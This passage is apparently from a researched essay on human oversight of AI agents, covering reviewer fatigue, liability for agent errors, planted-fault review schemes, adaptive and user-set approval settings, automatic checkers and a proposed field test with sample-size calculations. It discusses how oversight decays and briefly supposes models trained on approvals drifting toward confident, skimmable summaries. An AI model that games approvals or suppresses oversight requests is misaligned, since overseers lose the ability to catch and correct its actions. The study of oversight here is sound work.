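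AI models also change. An autopilot's behaviour stays much the same for years, so what a pilot learns about it remains true. A new version of an AI model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be of kinds that the user has not learned to look for. Any threshold based on the old version's error rate also becomes out of date. If serious faults fall from one in 50 of the changes a model makes to one in 200, each review becomes less worthwhile, and reviewers see too few faults to stay alert.

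Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible cycle. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, and because developers train models partly on users' approvals, the next version could produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues have not shown this happening, but it is a risk that does not arise with a cockpit computer that follows fixed rules.

### Who answers when the agent did not ask

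Suppose an AI agent judges a payment to be routine, does not ask about it, and sends the money to the wrong account. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law must hold some person or company responsible. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* lists the candidates as the programmer, the developer of the model, the user and the regulated institution.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule narrow, and defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that someone else was partly at fault. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes two cases that also support holding companies liable for their software. A Canadian tribunal held an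 airline liable for its chatbot's wrong statements about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In a case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, a US court reasoned that the software could count as the employer's agent, which might make the vendor directly liable.

The EU's new rules on defective products apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under these rules a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. The rules would therefore not cover the misdirected payment. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

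Companies cannot use a contract to escape liability under the new rules, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The rules also cover changing models. A maker can normally avoid liability for a defect that appeared after the sale, but not if its own software update caused it, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. The EU also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability but withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left.

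Liability may have given manufacturers of adaptive cockpits a reason to leave decisions to the pilot, and it may give developers of AI agents a reason to ask for approval too often. Asking takes a developer almost no effort, and the user's approval is evidence that a person accepted the action, which a developer would want if California juries can divide the blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording every approval against a named person, so that a thoughtless approval can be traced to whoever gave it. It concedes that the quality of that person's judgement is outside the system.

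The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the whole system fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to a nurse who is blamed for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people into a chain of AI agents merely to absorb liability, and warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. A developer's legal interest in asking for frequent approvals therefore conflicts with the reviewer's need for fewer requests. Approvals may also protect developers less than they hope, as the verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash suggests.

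### Who pays for attention

AI agents avoid most of the costs of adaptive cockpits. They need no sensors on the operator, and a developer can spread the cost of the software over all its customers. The main remaining expense is people's time, which buyers of AI usually want to save. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that if a person had to review each decision, the technology would "slow to a crawl".

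Schemes that save time, such as automatic approval, therefore sell themselves. Those that keep people practised or alert have to earn back the time they take. In an invented example, an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Five planted faults a month, at ten minutes each, take ten hours a year and cost $1,000. Half a day without AI every two weeks takes 104 hours, or $10,400 of pay, though the engineer still gets some work done. Suppose that the engineer reviews four serious faults a year and that each costs $20,000 if it gets through. Raising the share caught from 60% to 75% is then worth

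4 × 0.15 × $20,000 = $12,000 a year.

Planted faults would pay for themselves with a tenth of that improvement, while the practice would need a much larger share of it.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support both to feedback from planted faults and to keeping up skills. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the other three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better aimed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement, so it is only weak evidence that feedback from planted faults would help. The evidence for keeping up skills comes from comparing participants. Those who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.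 Experience with AI agents made no difference.

Buyers may not act on this even if it is true. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty", and another said people who did not use AI would fall behind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and not letting people review work they would benefit from approving. Such changes would reduce an employer's output now in return for fewer errors later. Article 14 may lead some buyers to make them from December 2027, but only for high-risk systems.

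### Let the system adapt

Researchers and developers disagree about what to do next. Some want the system to adjust how much it does or how often it asks, because reviewers have limited attention, and it varies. Conklin and colleagues argue that a system that ignores this provides only the appearance of oversight. People also cannot be relied on to ask for help, because they often do not notice that they have stopped checking. One of the 12 users, asked about accepting AI output without thought when very busy, said, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

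Johnson's meta-analysis gives this approach some general, though uncertain, support. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) studied people designing improvements to ChatWise, an AI tool for learners, and most wanted its guidance to adjust automatically to their expertise. One found its feedback too generic and did not want to have to explain a basic programming term in a prompt. Most also wanted control over how the adjustment worked, so they were asking for a mix of adaptive and adaptable automation. These preferences do not show which arrangement would help people catch more errors.

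The main weakness is that approval times and counts are poor measures of attention, so a system that responds to them may hide work from a person who was reading carefully. The system could also cause the inattention it was meant to compensate for, so Conklin and colleagues added forced-review sampling to their design.

### Let the person set it

Others would leave the setting to the people responsible, since users know how serious a mistake would be. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more closely than trivial work. This is sensible, but software can only estimate which work is important. A person who has chosen the setting also knows which actions run unchecked and is more clearly responsible for the result.

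Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, rather than let it follow automatically from the agent's abilities. They define five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and suggest certificates of autonomy as a way to govern agents. If a developer fixes the level in advance, however, the automation is static. It is adaptable only if users can move between levels.

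The evidence on how well users choose is discouraging. Many Claude Code users loosened the controls with standing rules, and Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from letting people choose how much explanation they saw. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people do have some sense of their own effort. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they succeeded. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, when those who had found a fault already knew that their checking had worked. Even people who know they have checked less than usual may not know that the check was inadequate.

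### Stop depending on vigilance

A third group would make the automation, or the safeguards around it, safe enough that nobody has to pay constant attention. The FAA distinguishes supervised automation, which a pilot must watch, from alternative automation, which must be reliable enough to run unwatched. An agent that needs a user's approval to delete files is not really supervised if the user has stopped reading the requests. An agent that edits files in a folder where the user can undo every change is closer to alternative automation.

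*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents produce more than people can review, and that scrutiny can decay unnoticed long before anything fails. Some safeguards keep working when nobody is paying attention. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a separate control program that decides when a person must approve an action, so the agent can't suppress the request. After approval, the program carries out only that exact action. If requests become too frequent, the agent loses some of its permissions or a second person must approve.

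To see how such layers combine, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and an automatic checker stops 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's did in its experiment. About every nine days, one dangerous action gets through. If users can undo nine out of ten of those, lasting damage occurs about once every three months. That may be acceptable on a programmer's laptop, but not in a hospital or bank.

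Mitchell and colleagues object that developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do wrong, and that nobody has shown better training will remove the need for oversight. They also reject the view that people will simply adapt, because search engines return results for people to judge, while agents take actions that people are expected to authorise. Article 14 would in any case require human oversight of high-risk systems. Relying on safeguards instead of vigilance is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

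### A field test

Settling these disagreements would require facts that nobody has measured in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that research on what people do in real settings is only beginning.

A field test could randomly assign software teams to four arrangements. In the first, the agent would ask for approval according to a fixed list. In the second, the system would vary its requests according to the reviewer's recent behaviour. In the third, users would choose the setting. In the fourth, the agent would work unsupervised, with automatic checks and limits on the damage it could do. Each team would use a single arrangement, because colleagues copy each other's habits. Researchers would plant the same realistic faults in every group's work, count how many each arrangement stopped,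 and remove the rest before release. They would repeat the count after six months to see whether any benefit lasted. They would also record the time people spent and the harmless actions each arrangement blocked.

The number of planted faults needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares caught under the two arrangements. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If unaided reviewers catch 60% and a scheme should reach 75%, this comes to about 150 faults per group.

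The formula assumes that each result is independent, but a careful reviewer will catch most of the faults and a careless one will miss most of them. Suppose that each reviewer receives five faults and each team has six reviewers, that results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, and that results from different members of a team have a correlation of 0.05. The researchers must then multiply the number of faults by

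1 + (4 × 0.2) + (5 × 5 × 0.05) = 3.05.

| Shares caught | Faults per group, if independent | Faults per group, allowing for clustering | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against 75% | 150 | 460 | 16 |
| 39% against 54% | 170 | 520 | 18 |
| 75% against 80% | 1,090 | 3,300 | 110 |

The second row starts from the 39% that participants achieved in the Python experiment and shows that a wrong guess about the starting point matters little. The third row shows that with 16 teams in each group, or 384 reviewers in all, the test could show that a scheme clearly beats a fixed list of requests but could not rank two good schemes.

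Several details could spoil the result. In the Python experiment, the share of people who found a hidden fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so every group would need the same mixture of easy and hard faults. The planted faults might also keep reviewers alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests the effect is brief, though the second figure comes from only six people. If the model changed during the test, all the groups would have to switch on the same day. Staff would need to know that planted faults were possible, and managers should not see individual results.

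If the adaptive group still caught many more faults than the others after six months, there would be a good case for letting the system adjust itself. If users who chose their own settings did as well as the adaptive group, the simpler adaptable scheme would be preferable. If reviewers in every group had slipped back towards the level of those with a fixed list, the money would be better spent on automatic checks and ways to undo mistakes.
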